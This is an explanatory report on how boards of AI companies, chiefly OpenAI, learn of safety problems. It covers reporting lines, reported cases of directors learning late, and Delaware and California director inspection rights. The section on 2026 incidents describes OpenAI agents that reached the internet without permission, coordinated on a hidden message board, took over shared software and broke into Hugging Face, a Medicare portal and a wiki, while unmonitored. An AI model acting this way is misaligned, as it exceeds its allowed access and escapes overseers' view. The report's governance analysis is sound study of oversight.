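# Board information rights and safety reporting lines in AI companies

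## How a board learns what happens inside an AI company

Board information rights entitle a company's directors to see specified material, either automatically or on request. Reporting lines determine whom a person or team answers to, and who appoints, pays, assesses and removes them. Together they determine most of what a board knows. They matter at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because the dangers of these models often show up first in internal tests and logs. Directors do not run those tests and usually hear about them from the executives whose work they have to judge.

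### What a board does

Delaware's *General Corporation Law* governs Anthropic, OpenAI's operating company and many other big American businesses. Under this law, a board either manages the company itself or directs others who manage it. Boards of large companies nearly always leave the managing to others. Management, meaning the chief executive and the officers below, runs the business day to day and answers to the board. The board picks the chief executive and can dismiss them, sets the broad strategy and oversees risk. Directors owe the company and its stockholders duties of loyalty and care, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, a public guide to the law.

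Some directors are also executives, such as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Independent directors hold no executive job and have no material tie to the company beyond their board seat. That distance makes them better judges of management, but it also means they are rarely at the company. Many have demanding jobs elsewhere. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, as one of two members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced the appointment of Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, to its board. He remains a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

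A full board has little time together, so it delegates detailed work to committees. Delaware law lets a committee of even one director exercise most of the board's authority. The best-known example is the audit committee, whose independent directors oversee financial reporting and the auditors. A committee can read more and ask more questions than the full board can, but the other directors then depend on what it reports to them. The law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees or board committees.

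### Information asymmetry

MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Boards Can Be Better* defines information asymmetry as the difference between the information available to management and what reaches the board. Jonas Schuett, a governance researcher, treats it as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) depends on another (the agent) who knows more and may want something different. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), he points out that part-time directors rely on information from executives, who may tell the board what they think it wants to hear.

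A board can miss a safety concern even when nobody lies. For example, a researcher might find that a model helps with one step of making a pathogen in some fraction of attempts. The team lead writes a paragraph about it, and a vice-president reduces that to a line on a slide, marked green because the safeguards passed their own test. Each step is defensible, but the directors still haven't learned what worried the researcher.

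MIT Sloan Management Review cites one survey in which more than two-thirds of directors had no access to independent channels of information. The article dates from the aftermath of the mortgage crisis and covers companies in general, so the figure is weak evidence about AI boards in 2026. *A Theory of Board Control and Size* (2005) gives a theoretical reason to expect the problem to persist. In its economic model, insiders and outside directors have partly conflicting interests, so neither group chooses to share everything it knows.

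Management can leave a board ignorant by selecting papers to suit itself or by burying directors in raw data with little explanation, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. Directors in the magazine's focus group admitted that they did not always have the skills to interpret specialised material. This problem seems likely to be worse with AI, where the raw data may be thousands of transcripts of a model trying to break into a computer.

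Directors know less about a company than its managers do. Kirwan, Redmond and Brennan (2017), in *Information asymmetry is good for effective boards*, argue that this gap is a condition of good oversight, because managers who face less-informed directors have to explain themselves and state what would otherwise stay implicit. This is a fair description of a good board meeting, but it applies only to subjects that come up, since a director cannot ask about a test result she does not know exists.

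### From training to release

A frontier model begins with a training run. Over weeks or months, the company uses large amounts of data and computing power to adjust the model, saving versions called checkpoints along the way. A board could hear about a large run before it starts, when the main facts are the cost and what management expects the model to be able to do.

During and after training, staff run capability evaluations, which test what the model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Schuett notes that the people who run these tests at checkpoints are often the people building the model, who have reasons to play down a bad result. A separate team or an outside group may test the model again before release. If the company has set a danger threshold in advance, an obvious time to tell directors is when a result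 crosses it. Evaluations miss some capabilities, and developers discover some of these long after release.

In its safety assessment, the safety team then gives its judgement of whether the model's risks are acceptable, along with its reasons and any dissent. OpenAI (2025) said in February of that year that its internal Safety Advisory Group weighed risk levels and safeguards and made recommendations to the company's leadership, while a board committee oversaw major releases. Under an arrangement like this, directors could receive either the assessment itself or management's account of it. Management's account is shorter and could easily leave out a minority view among the safety staff.

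Employees commonly use a model inside the company before customers see it, for instance to write code or run experiments. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) observe in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that external checks still mostly don't cover the risks of this internal use. In July 2026, for example, agents taking part in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face, as the research group METR reported the following month. A rule requiring management to tell the board before a public launch would not have covered that test.

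When people talk about informing a board, they usually mean telling it about a public release, partly because OpenAI's directors reportedly learned of ChatGPT's 2022 launch only after it had happened. After release, the company monitors the model and writes incident reports, which are internal records of events in which a model or a safeguard caused harm, nearly did, or behaved outside its authorised scope. Incidents can also occur at any earlier stage. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November 2026, called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. That is an allegation, but if the number is even roughly right, someone has to decide which incidents to report to the directors.

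The pace of model releases also makes it harder for a board to stay informed. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major releases at roughly 110 days. If a board meets once a quarter, a worrying evaluation, the debate about it and the decision to release could all happen between two meetings.

### Four routes to a director

A board gets most of its facts from board papers, the documents and presentations that executives prepare for a meeting. OpenAI said in September 2024 that company leadership would brief its board's Safety and Security Committee on the safety evaluations of major models, and that the committee would receive regular reports on technical assessments. Relying on executives has advantages because they know the context and have to act on the board's decisions, but they also choose which information to include.

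A direct line is a reporting line to the board or its committee that does not pass through the chief executive. The established corporate example is internal audit, which checks whether a company's controls work and reports its findings to the board. Schuett explains that the chief risk officer tells directors how large the risks are, while the head of internal audit tells them how far to trust that report. Directors often hear from such people in executive session, without management present. A safety team could also have a direct line, but occasionally sending the board a copy of its work is not enough if the chief executive still sets the team's pay and can remove its head.

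Individual employees can also complain to directors, even if their job gives them no channel to the board. This is the least predictable route, since it depends on one person's willingness to take a risk. If the complaint is an open letter, the warning reaches directors late and very publicly. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that in October 2026 three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed published an open letter addressed to the board and its safety committee, among others. OpenAI said that it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information and that raising safety concerns had nothing to do with it.

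The last way a board can learn what happens inside the company is through outsiders. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro reports that the assessors can see some of what OpenAI's own researchers use, including model checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems. Their access to people is more limited. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes terms under which Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation if it is contacted by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

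Such assessors may find things that directors would never otherwise hear about, but they differ from a board adviser, an outside expert whom the board or its committee chooses and instructs. ITPro notes that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers. A board adviser works on the directors' questions, including awkward ones such as whether management's paper left something out.

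Using all of these routes could leave a board more confused. When several groups report to directors without coordinating, the reports pile up and gaps between them go unnoticed. Schuett calls this "assurance fatigue", a phrase borrowed from the auditing literature.

### Being told, being asked and being able to stop

Proposals for stronger boards often conflate the right to be informed of a decision, the right to be consulted on it, and the power to stop it. Suppose management plans to release a model. If directors have a right to be informed, management must tell them about the release, but can then go ahead whatever they think. A duty to notify the board works this way. If directors have a right to be consulted, management must hear their views while the decision is still open, but may overrule them. If they have a power to stop the decision, management cannot release the model over their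 objection.

In practice, timing separates informing the board from consulting it. An email to directors an hour before launch would satisfy a duty merely to inform them, but it would not count as consultation.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a right to information, which it receives through briefings from the company's leadership. Together with the full board, it has authority to delay a release until it is satisfied about safety. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that has scrutinised OpenAI's restructuring, also lists the power to halt a model's release among the rights of the company's controlling foundation. But the committee can act only on problems it has heard about, and the leaders who brief it are also responsible for the releases it might delay.

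A board that cannot veto a specific decision can still act on what it learns by replacing the chief executive. But boards act by majority vote, so a director who receives an alarming report has to persuade colleagues, who may have seen only the summary.

### Where the board sits

How closely directors are connected to a company's research depends on the company's structure. OpenAI has two boards. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company legally required to pursue a stated public mission as well as its owners' returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation appoints all of the group's directors and can replace them at any time, and most members of the foundation's board also sit on the group's board. The safety committee belongs to the foundation. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, attends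 the group's board meetings as an observer, which gives him access to information but no vote.

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, has a single board, but an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, chooses a majority of it. The forum writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted seven seats in October 2026, before the company's planned public share sale: four for the trust to fill, two for holders of common stock and one for preferred investors. One of the trust's seats was vacant, so its appointees held half of the occupied seats. The trustees can elect and remove directors, but NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no power in the prospectus for them to dismiss the chief executive directly. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, also chairs the board, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* notes. A chair normally has a large say over the agenda,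 which can affect what the board learns. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, is an independent director.

Google and Meta have no separate board for AI. The board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, oversees search, advertising, YouTube, cloud computing and self-driving cars as well as the models that Google DeepMind trains. Meta's directors oversee Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp along with its AI work. At either company, an evaluation result has to pass through the AI unit's leadership and then the parent company's before it reaches the directors, who may also have an antitrust case and the quarter's advertising revenue to discuss at the same meeting.

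## Reported cases of directors who learned late

A board may learn of an event late because management withheld it, because management didn't know either, or because nobody had a duty to report it. The cause matters for reform, since a rule designed to get around a secretive chief executive does little when the chief executive doesn't know either. The best-known cases all come from OpenAI. Former directors have described what they weren't told in 2022 and 2023, and a series of incidents in 2026 showed how slowly information could move inside the company.

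### ChatGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, sat on the nonprofit's board. In a May 2024 podcast interview, she said that the board had no advance notice of the launch and "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*. She must have meant the outside directors, because CEO Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever were also on the board.

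OpenAI has responded that the ChatGPT launch looked minor at the time. In *Open AI's ChatGPT surprises founders with mass adoption*, Ledwaba quotes the company's senior counsel, Haidee Schwartz, who told a South African inquiry that ChatGPT was a free research preview of technology that had been public for some time, and that its popularity surprised the company. Software developers had been able to use the underlying model, GPT-3.5, since March 2022. Bret Taylor, who became OpenAI's chair after the November 2023 upheaval, and fellow director Larry Summers made the same argument in The Economist in 2024.

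This is a good answer to the charge of concealment, since few executives would call a special board meeting about a chat interface for a model that was already eight months old. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about lack of notice, because management's forecast turned out to be badly wrong and the outside directors never got the chance to make their own. How odd the omission looks also depends on what else Altman was telling the board that autumn. It would be striking if he was taking directors through minor product decisions, but much less so if the board met rarely and talked mostly about money.

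Toner did not cite any rule that required Altman to tell the board before a launch, so on the public evidence, nobody had to tell the directors about ChatGPT in advance.

### The Startup Fund

The OpenAI Startup Fund, launched in 2021, invests in young AI companies. OpenAI presented it as the company's own fund, but Altman legally owned it. Toner said in the same podcast interview that Altman never told the board he owned the fund, even though he regularly described himself as a director with no financial interest in the company.

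According to *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, the outside directors found out in the summer of 2023, when one of them overheard dinner party guests discussing the fund and who would get its profits. The directors then began asking questions, and it took them some time to get a clear explanation.

OpenAI has said that putting the fund in Altman's name was the quickest way to start it, that the arrangement was meant to be temporary, and that he made no money from it. He gave up control in 2024. If this is right, the directors' complaint is only about disclosure. It is still serious, because a board needs to know which of its members are independent, and usually only the person with the interest can be counted on to know about it. Of the early cases, this one most easily fits the description of withheld information, although Toner's account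 of what Altman told the board is unsworn and she voted to dismiss him.

### GPT-4 and the Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor at the time, built products on OpenAI's models, so the two companies set up a joint panel, called the Deployment Safety Board, to review powerful models before either company released them. OpenAI's directors did not attend the panel's reviews and depended on executives to tell them what it had decided.

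Hagey reports two disputes about the panel, both from around the winter of 2022. In one, Altman told the directors that the panel had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one. Bloomberg reported that in the podcast interview, Toner accused Altman more broadly of giving the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, without naming this episode.

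The discrepancy shows the value of asking for the original document. Toner could catch the error because there was a written record and she knew to ask for it. The error doesn't prove an intention to deceive, since an executive can misremember which of several features has cleared a review.

In the other dispute, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with some Bing users in India before the Deployment Safety Board had approved the test. According to Hagey, the outside directors learned of this when an OpenAI employee stopped one of them after a board meeting. The meeting had lasted hours, and management had not mentioned the skipped review.

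Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the allegation public in June 2024 through Kevin Roose of The New York Times. Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model, then confirmed that a small trial had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the panel had not reviewed it beforehand. That is no longer in dispute, but it's less clear when Altman learned of the trial, which Microsoft ran, and whether he had any duty to report it to the directors. If he knew before the meeting and said nothing, he withheld the information. If Microsoft had not told him either, management lacked information that the employee who spoke up had.

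### The dismissal of November 2023

By autumn 2023 the outside directors had begun collecting evidence from people who worked with Altman. Sutskever testified in an October 2025 deposition that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman at their request. The deposition was for Musk v. OpenAI, the lawsuit that co-founder Elon Musk brought against the company. The memo accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Sutskever sent it only to the outside directors, Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, because he feared that Altman would find a way to suppress the matter if he heard about it.

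Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. So the two most senior technical people at the company held material that the outside directors considered important, and one of them, Sutskever, was himself a director. Sutskever said he had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year. For much of that time, the outside directors apparently didn't know how worried he was.

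On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Staff threatened to leave en masse, and he returned within days under a new board. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, only D'Angelo kept a seat. Toner later said that Altman could always explain each episode innocently, but that after years of such episodes the four could no longer believe what he told them (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

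The new board commissioned the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. The firm had examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed former directors, executives and others. It concluded that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors. In its view, the directors had acted within their discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. It also found that they had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns.

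Taylor relied on this review when he replied to Toner's interview. He said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the subject and pointed out that the great majority of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement. He and Summers wrote in The Economist that they had found Altman forthcoming in months of close contact. Altman said in March 2024 that he should have handled his disagreement with a former director with more grace and care.

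The review contradicts Toner less than people on both sides have assumed. She also said the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, and she rejected speculation that a technical advance had frightened them. WilmerHale's published findings don't settle whether he gave the board accurate information about the safety processes, the Startup Fund or the trial in India. They do support him on another point, that the directors judged him on material he'd had no chance to answer.

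Some of that material was weak. Sutskever acknowledged in his deposition that he had taken much of it from Murati and that part of what he believed he knew was second-hand. Even when information reaches directors without passing through the chief executive, someone else may have filtered it.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026 on its agents' break-in at Hugging Face lets readers follow the news through the company almost day by day. The agents had been leaving each other notes in shared software that the company calls a message board, and had reached the internet without permission.

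| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents reach the internet and use the message board | An internal team sees instances of both |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | Responders trace it to a hacking evaluation, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5–6 July | An outage leads to a security incident | Leaders of the response learn that agents took over the shared software, but not what the message board meant |
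| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI doesn't detect it |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19–20 July | Another alert sets off an investigation | Responders connect OpenAI's agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public knows, and OpenAI mentions briefings to a board committee |

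Fifty-five days passed between the first internal observation and the discovery that OpenAI's own agents were behind the attack. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, summarise the August report as an admission that the company knew of the unauthorised internet access in late May. One team had seen the access, but OpenAI wrote that neither the message board nor its significance was apparent to the leaders handling the incident in early July. On 6 July the company told the software's outside supplier about the flaw that agents had exploited, and it resumed its hacking evaluations the next day.

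In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI conceded that it had escalated early signs of misbehaviour badly and should have responded sooner to some of them. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed several warnings or failed to act on them.

The first sign that any director knew is in the public disclosure of 21 July, where OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the Safety and Security Committee on new restrictions on its research systems. The company had linked its agents to the attack only the day before, so either the briefings began very quickly or "regularly" referred to briefings it was planning. Three days after the disclosure, a spokesperson said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the review.

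It is not public when the committee first heard of the incident. The technical report ends with a list of key events, timed to the minute, which has no entry for telling the directors. There is also no public indication that they heard about the May observation, the June alert or the security incident of early July. This does not mean they heard nothing, because the list covers technical events rather than board communications, and someone may have phoned the committee's chair on 19 July.

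Some concerns had reached senior executives months before the attack. The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, published in late September 2026, describes emails in which two employees warned them that the newest models lacked proper monitoring during tests. The executives answered that testing had to go as fast as possible so the models could come out on time, and the employees said no further security measures followed. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising safety issues.

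Employees also told The New York Times that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman wasn't closely involved. If so, a board that heard about security only from Altman would have been one step further from the people with firsthand knowledge.

### The Medicare portal and other incidents

On 18 June 2026, about three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent got into a non-public part of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It accessed no personal health records. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), OpenAI learned of the breach in August, while reviewing past training incidents because of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach.

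Notice of the breach went to a department's generic email address. AP's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* reports that Australian officials weren't confident they understood what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public that week after a phone call with Altman. He complained about the delay and how the notice had arrived.

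Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October and gave two reasons for the company's response to the breach. He said it had wanted to establish more of the facts before contacting anyone (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He also said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and so wanted to deal with their technical counterparts (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). He said OpenAI would in future notify affected parties at once, even with partial information, and that it had alerted the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours.

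The two reasons Kwon gave for a government hearing late could easily delay news to directors too. Staff who are waiting for the full facts will also wait before briefing the board, and staff who see an event as technical may not think of the board at all. A breach of a foreign government's health system is a diplomatic and legal problem as well as a software fault, and outside directors might have seen that sooner than the engineers did.

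Public accounts of the Medicare breach don't show when OpenAI's directors learned of it. They could plausibly have heard in August, because the Safety and Security Committee was already overseeing the Hugging Face review and the discovery came out of related work. But OpenAI had said on 28 July that it would go over its findings with the committee once the review was complete. If executives kept to that plan, the directors might not have heard about the breach until then.

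OpenAI was also slow to disclose an incident in which a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki site. Nolan (2026) reported in September that the company confirmed it only after Reuters published the story, and that unnamed employees had known for weeks.

However, public silence about an incident is weak evidence of what directors know. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's technology. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reports that the company told its staff and board that April, but chose not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no customer or partner data. Management therefore gave the board at least one piece of bad news during the period Toner complains about. Late public disclosure in 2026 does not prove that the directors learned equally late.

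### Which delays a direct line could have shortened

A direct reporting line to the board would help most when information is being withheld. In the disputes over GPT-4, people below Altman knew, or could have looked up, what the Deployment Safety Board had approved. One of them did tell a director about India, but only because the two met after a meeting. If the head of safety had spoken to the directors regularly in executive session, they would not have depended on that encounter to find out.

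The Startup Fund case is different because even with a good channel for safety reports, the directors would not have learned who owned the fund. A safety team has no particular reason to know who owns an investment fund, and a researcher who did know might not see why it mattered. The directors would have needed a direct line from the company's lawyers, finance staff or auditors.

A direct reporting line to the board helps only if someone in the company knows about the problem. At the time of the Hugging Face break-in, no safety officer could have warned the board, because OpenAI hadn't detected it. The remedy was better monitoring. OpenAI already used automated monitors that scan a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had not switched them on for those evaluations. The company estimates that the current version of its monitors would have alerted the security team more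 than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An internal auditor with access to the board might have noticed beforehand that the evaluations weren't monitored, but only if someone had thought to check.

The weeks after 26 May are harder to judge because only one team had the knowledge. If that team had told a head of safety who answered to the board, the directors might have heard in early June. But the leaders of the incident response were still unaware of the message board's significance in July, so the first blockage was between teams, well below the chief executive. A direct line to the board from the top of the safety department would have carried no warning either. OpenAI's planned fixes address this lower level by setting out which signs of misbehaviour staff must escalate, which teams have to respond and who can stop a run. The four steps listed in the new protocol don't include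 notifying directors.

A direct line to the board would have helped with ChatGPT only if the person using it had thought the launch worth mentioning. The safety staff may well have shared management's view that it was a modest preview. A duty to notify the board of every public launch would have worked without that judgment. Similarly, once OpenAI had found the Medicare breach, a rule to tell directors within a fixed number of days of any unauthorised access to an outside system would have applied whether or not staff saw the problem as technical.

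The strongest argument from 2026 for a direct reporting line to the board is the case of two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives about monitoring. They had identified the problem months before the agents got out, but the executives they told were also responsible for releasing the models on time. It is not publicly known whether the warning also reached a director. If it didn't, the board missed its best chance to ask about the missing monitors beforehand.

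## What corporate law lets directors see and requires them to monitor

Every director of a Delaware company has a legal right to inspect almost any of its records, but the director has to ask. A director who heard, before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI's tests lacked proper monitoring could have demanded the evidence. Boards also have a duty to make a good-faith effort to have important information reported to them, including things directors haven't thought to ask about, though courts punish only extreme failures.

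### The right to inspect

Section 220(d) of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets any director examine the company's books and records and "other corporate records" for a purpose reasonably related to being a director. If the company refuses, the director can sue in the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's corporate disputes. Under the text published by the legal database Counsel Stack, the company must then prove that the director's purpose is improper, whereas a stockholder who wants more than the list of stockholders must prove that the purpose is proper.

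Chancellor Bouchard explained in *John Schnatter v. Papa John's International, Inc* (2019) that to start such a case, a plaintiff must show only that he is a director, that he demanded inspection and that the company refused. John Schnatter, the founder of the pizza chain, had resigned as chairman after Forbes reported that he had used a racial slur in a training exercise. He was still a director, and he wanted to know how the other directors had handled the affair. The company replied that he only wanted to clear his name. Bouchard agreed that Schnatter had a personal interest, but found that he also had a genuine concern about how the company was run. Investigating possible mismanagement is a proper purpose, and a director does not have to produce evidence of mismanagement first.

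Under this standard, a director who wants to check management's account of a model's risks against the test results almost certainly has a proper purpose.

The best-known statement of the right comes from a dispute at Morgans Hotel Group. In March 2013, Jason Kalisman, a director, asked whether the board was working on any deal and was told that nothing was under way. Then, on a Friday, the company's lawyers emailed him notice of a board meeting the next day to approve a large recapitalisation, with eleven documents totalling 385 pages. He objected to the short notice and voted against the deal, but the other directors approved it.

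Kalisman sued, and the company tried to keep its lawyers' advice from him. Vice Chancellor Laster ruled in *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al* (2013) that a director's right to information is "essentially unfettered" and that a company cannot choose which directors receive which information. The right extends to legal advice given to the board, because the directors share responsibility for the company and are therefore joint clients of its lawyers. This could matter at an AI developer, since companies often have lawyers run sensitive investigations, which can protect the findings from disclosure in court.

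### Recognised exceptions

Laster listed three limits on a director's access to privileged legal material. The director can agree in advance to receive less. The board can openly form a special committee, which can keep its own lawyers' advice to itself. A director can also lose access when he and the company become such clear opponents that he can no longer expect the board's lawyers to be acting for him too. In Kalisman's case, this last limit applied only from the day of the vote, because the other directors had hidden their plans until then.

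A hostile majority can partly shut out a director by forming a special committee. The National Law Review's *Delaware Chancery Reiterates Directors Right to Access Corporation Information* describes a later case in which a director won access to most of the communications he sought, but not those between a special committee and its lawyers. If a developer's board formed a committee to investigate a safety incident and left out its most sceptical member, she might have to wait for the committee's legal advice. The exception protects legal advice and would not obviously cover the underlying test data.

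Apart from privileged material, the main exception to a director's right to inspect company records is an improper purpose. In *Bizzari v. Suburban Waste Services* (2016), the court refused inspection to a director who was angry with his partners and willing to compete with the company. JD Supra's *Bizzari v. Suburban Waste Services Inc* calls the decision "almost unprecedented". An AI developer could make a similar argument against a director with a stake in a rival laboratory.

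Laster wrote that a company cannot withhold information from a director merely because he might misuse it, though it can sue him if he does. Concrete evidence that he plans to misuse it could change the result. AI companies have unusually strong reasons to worry about leaks, because a test transcript might contain instructions for making a pathogen. But the court can attach conditions to inspection, such as having the director read transcripts on the company's premises with the most dangerous passages masked.

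### The 2025 amendments

In March 2025 Delaware amended section 220, mostly by narrowing stockholders' inspection rights. The section now limits "books and records" to a list of mainly formal documents, such as minutes and the materials given to the board when it acts. *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) notes that informal email isn't on the list. *New Day, New Rules* (Micheletti, Parker and Rosenello, 2026) says the aim was to curtail broad inspection by stockholders.

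The new definition applies to all of section 220, including subsection (d), which covers directors. On its own, it would have limited directors largely to papers the board had already received. The Delaware State Senate's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025) avoided this by adding "other corporate records" to section 220(d). More amendments took effect in August 2026, but Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) lists changes to only three sections, and section 220 is not one of them.

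The statute doesn't define "other corporate records". Before the amendments, in *Chammas v. NavLink* (2016), the court distinguished records that a director may inspect from communications that he may not. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains Director Right To Information* advises directors to ask for what they need rather than for "all communications", which might include routine daily exchanges. Evaluation logs seem much easier to classify as corporate records than chat messages, because a developer keeps them as evidence of what its model can do.

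### California's "absolute right"

California's law looks stronger because it gives every director an "absolute right" to inspect and copy documents of every kind at any reasonable time, with no mention of purpose. *Corporations Code section 1602*, as published by Public.Law, also covers subsidiaries and lets a director send an agent, which would help a director who can't interpret evaluation logs herself.

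| | Delaware director | Delaware stockholder | California director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Books and records, and other corporate records | Mainly formal documents such as minutes and board papers | Documents of every kind |
| Purpose | Company must prove it improper | Stockholder must prove it proper | Statute requires none |
| Subsidiaries' records | Not mentioned | Covered, with conditions | Covered |

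A director's "absolute" inspection right has limits. *When Is A Director's Inspection Right Not Absolute?* (California Corporate & Securities Law, 2010) describes one case in which a court held that a director who had sued his company could lose the right, and another in which a director lost it by leaving the board. Companies also sometimes refuse directors who invoke the right, as a bank holding company did in a dispute described by FindHOALaw, citing conflicts of interest.

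As written, the California section applies to out-of-state corporations with their principal office in California, which would include OpenAI and Anthropic. But a director of either company would probably face a dispute over which state's law governs. Delaware's Court of Chancery has held that a section 220 demand on a company based in California must go through Delaware's courts, according to Mondaq's *A Primer on Delaware Books and Records Demands Pursuant to Section 220*. Section 220(d) is therefore the safer basis for a request.

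### When the chief executive refuses

Suppose management tells the board a new model has passed its biological weapons tests. One director has doubts and asks for the raw logs. The chief executive refuses because they contain trade secrets and dangerous information.

Her quickest option is to ask the other directors for support. If a majority agrees, the board can order the chief executive to hand over the logs without going to court.

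The law still supports a director's request for information if the other directors stay neutral. In *In re WeWork Litigation* (2020), WeWork's management had withheld privileged communications from two directors on the ground that it was caught between two factions of the board. Chancellor Bouchard held that management could not do this on its own authority, since it answers to the board. If a chief executive can't unilaterally withhold legal advice from a director, it is hard to see how he could withhold test results.

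She should then send a written demand that identifies the model, the tests and her reason for wanting the logs. A stockholder can sue if a company ignores a demand for five business days, but section 220(d) sets no such deadline for a director's demand. Once the company refuses, she can sue. The company must then prove that her purpose is improper, and on these facts she would probably win.

But by then customers might have been using the model for months. Schnatter made his demand on 18 July 2018 and sued eight days later, after the company had rejected most of it. The trial was on 1 October, which is fast for a lawsuit. The ruling came on 15 January 2019, 181 days after the demand, even though the two sides had already resolved their disputes over thirteen of the seventeen categories of documents. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major AI releases are 110 days apart. At that pace, the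 next model would be on the market before such a ruling.

The Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog's *Recent Chancery Ruling Underscores Basics of Stockholder Right to Demand Corporate Records* (2022) reports that plaintiffs suing under section 220 should get a trial date within 90 days. Some cases take longer. In *Schank v. Arizona Isotopes Science Research Corporation* (2025), Molina dealt with four witnesses and more than 300 exhibits, and issued her report three months after the parties' final submissions. Three to six months therefore seems a realistic estimate for a contested request.

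A court can act within days if a director has already sued to stop a particular decision, but a director who only wants to read some logs has no such case under way. Laster ruled two days after Kalisman filed his motion, when Kalisman was seeking documents for an urgent challenge to the recapitalisation.

Even so, the right can work without a trial. Directors rarely sue, which Morris James attributes to the strength of their right. A general counsel who knows that the company will lose has good reason to tell the chief executive to comply. But lawsuits would also be rare if directors seldom asked for anything, and the prospect of spending six months suing their own company may deter them.

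### Access on request and automatic reporting

A director can use a right to inspect records only if they know what to request. The director in the example knew the tests existed and had a reason to doubt the summary. In June 2026, OpenAI's outside directors could have demanded records of the message board that the company's agents were using, but apparently only some employees knew about it.

A director can get around some of this by asking for lists. She could request an index of every dangerous-capability test in the past quarter, or the log of security alerts, and then pick out individual items. These requests are specific enough to avoid the problem with "all communications". But section 220(d) gives her a right to examine records, and does not explicitly require anyone to write a report, explain a chart or tell her the index is incomplete.

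In the Delaware Court of Chancery case *Jose Mellado, D.M.D. v. ACPDO Parent Inc* (2023), Jose Mellado, a director of ACPDO Parent, sought something closer to continuing access. After the company resisted his request for thirteen categories of records, he asked the court to also cover documents that he "will request in the future". In its letter, the court stressed that his duties as a director were continuing and that he needed access to perform them. The parties then argued over an order that would last as long as he was a director, though he would still have had to make each request himself.

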